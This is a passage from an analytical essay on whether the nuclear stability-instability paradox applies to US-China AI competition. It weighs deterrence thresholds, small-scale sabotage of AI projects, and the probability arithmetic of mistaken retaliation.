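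Bailo and Goldsmith instead used synthetic control, which combines several partly similar cases to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons. They applied it to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one pair fitted the prediction that conflict rises substantially when both states have nuclear weapons. The paradox is therefore a plausible account of how some rivals behave, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a general law.

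### Sabotage between nuclear powers

The paradox could apply to AI in two ways. In the first, nuclear deterrence between the United States and China makes it safer for either to sabotage the other's AI projects. If China disabled an American AI cluster with malware, the United States would be very unlikely to answer with a nuclear strike. China can expect this, and may judge the sabotage worth the smaller retaliation it would probably face.

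Kapur's mechanism could also protect the saboteur, B. If A has the stronger conventional forces, it might want to bomb the facility behind the sabotage but hold back because the conflict could escalate to nuclear war. That risk, rather than its absence, would give B room to sabotage A.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. A week's delay caused by sabotage might therefore matter little early in the race but seem intolerable near the end.

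Advanced AI might also undermine Snyder's first step. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. Even if he is right, a state that feared for its nuclear forces might act hastily in a crisis, and small acts of sabotage would no longer be safe.

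### Small attacks beneath an AI deterrent

The other application replaces nuclear war with large-scale sabotage of AI projects, the central threat in MAIM. Suppose A and B could each wreck the other's largest data centres, and this deters both from trying to gain dominance or starting a campaign of destruction. B could still steal a trained model or delay a training run by a week, because A would be unlikely to risk its own data centres over so small a loss. Ten such delays might harm A as much as one large attack, but no single delay would justify wrecking B's data centres in response.

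Both versions of the argument require that both sides recognise the same threshold, that both believe the top-level response would be carried out, and that a victim can tell small attacks from large ones.

| Requirement | Nuclear deterrence between the US and China | Threat to wreck large AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised threshold | Clear for nuclear use, unclear for damage to AI projects | No agreed line |
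| Believed response | Strong for a nuclear attack, doubtful for sabotage | Untested, and the sabotage might fail |
| Small attacks distinguishable from large ones | Usually, unless an intrusion reaches nuclear command systems | Often not, because access for spying may also allow destruction |

The nuclear version meets these requirements fairly well, but the AI version doesn't yet meet any of them. For instance, if B doubts that A could wreck B's data centres, A has no stable deterrent against large attacks, and B may attempt large sabotage as well as small. Small attacks might be common then too, but the cause would be weak deterrence at every level.

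Clarifying the threshold could encourage small attacks, because B would no longer have to guess how far below it to stay. If A announced that it would respond massively to any attack causing more than a month's delay, B could reasonably infer that causing a three-week delay was safer than before. A could still answer small attacks with small replies, but the threat of a massive response would do little to prevent those attacks.

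### More incidents, more chances for an error

Snyder's argument assumes that small attacks stay small in the victim's eyes. A might instead mistake espionage for the start of a large attack, or blame B for serious damage that a third state caused. Suppose each incident has a fixed, independent chance of leading A by mistake to make a top-level response. If that chance is ε and there are n incidents, the chance of at least one such response is

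1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Nobody knows the true value of ε, so the rates in the table are assumptions.

| Error rate per incident (ε) | 10 incidents | 50 incidents | 200 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

A clearer threshold could therefore make the rivalry more dangerous even though it makes each incident safer. Suppose the clearer threshold halves the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, but B feels safe enough to raise the number of incidents from 10 to 50 a year. The yearly chance of a mistaken top-level response then rises from 9.6 to 22.2 percent. When the error rate is low, the total risk rises if the number of incidents grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

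Frequent small attacks also make false alarms more convincing, as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose A has the monitors from the earlier example, with their 5 percent false-alarm rate, and retaliates only when an attack is more likely than not. A would ignore alarms if B attacked in one month out of 100. If B attacked in one month out of five, A would retaliate after every alarm, including the false alarms that hardware faults cause in 4 percent of all months.

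The error rate probably wouldn't stay fixed. Governments might learn to treat small intrusions as routine, much as states have absorbed many cyberattacks without going to war. They might also grow less patient with each new incident, or repeat the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty sensors. A record without mistaken top-level responses would offer limited reassurance, because even with a 3 percent error rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 incidents without one.
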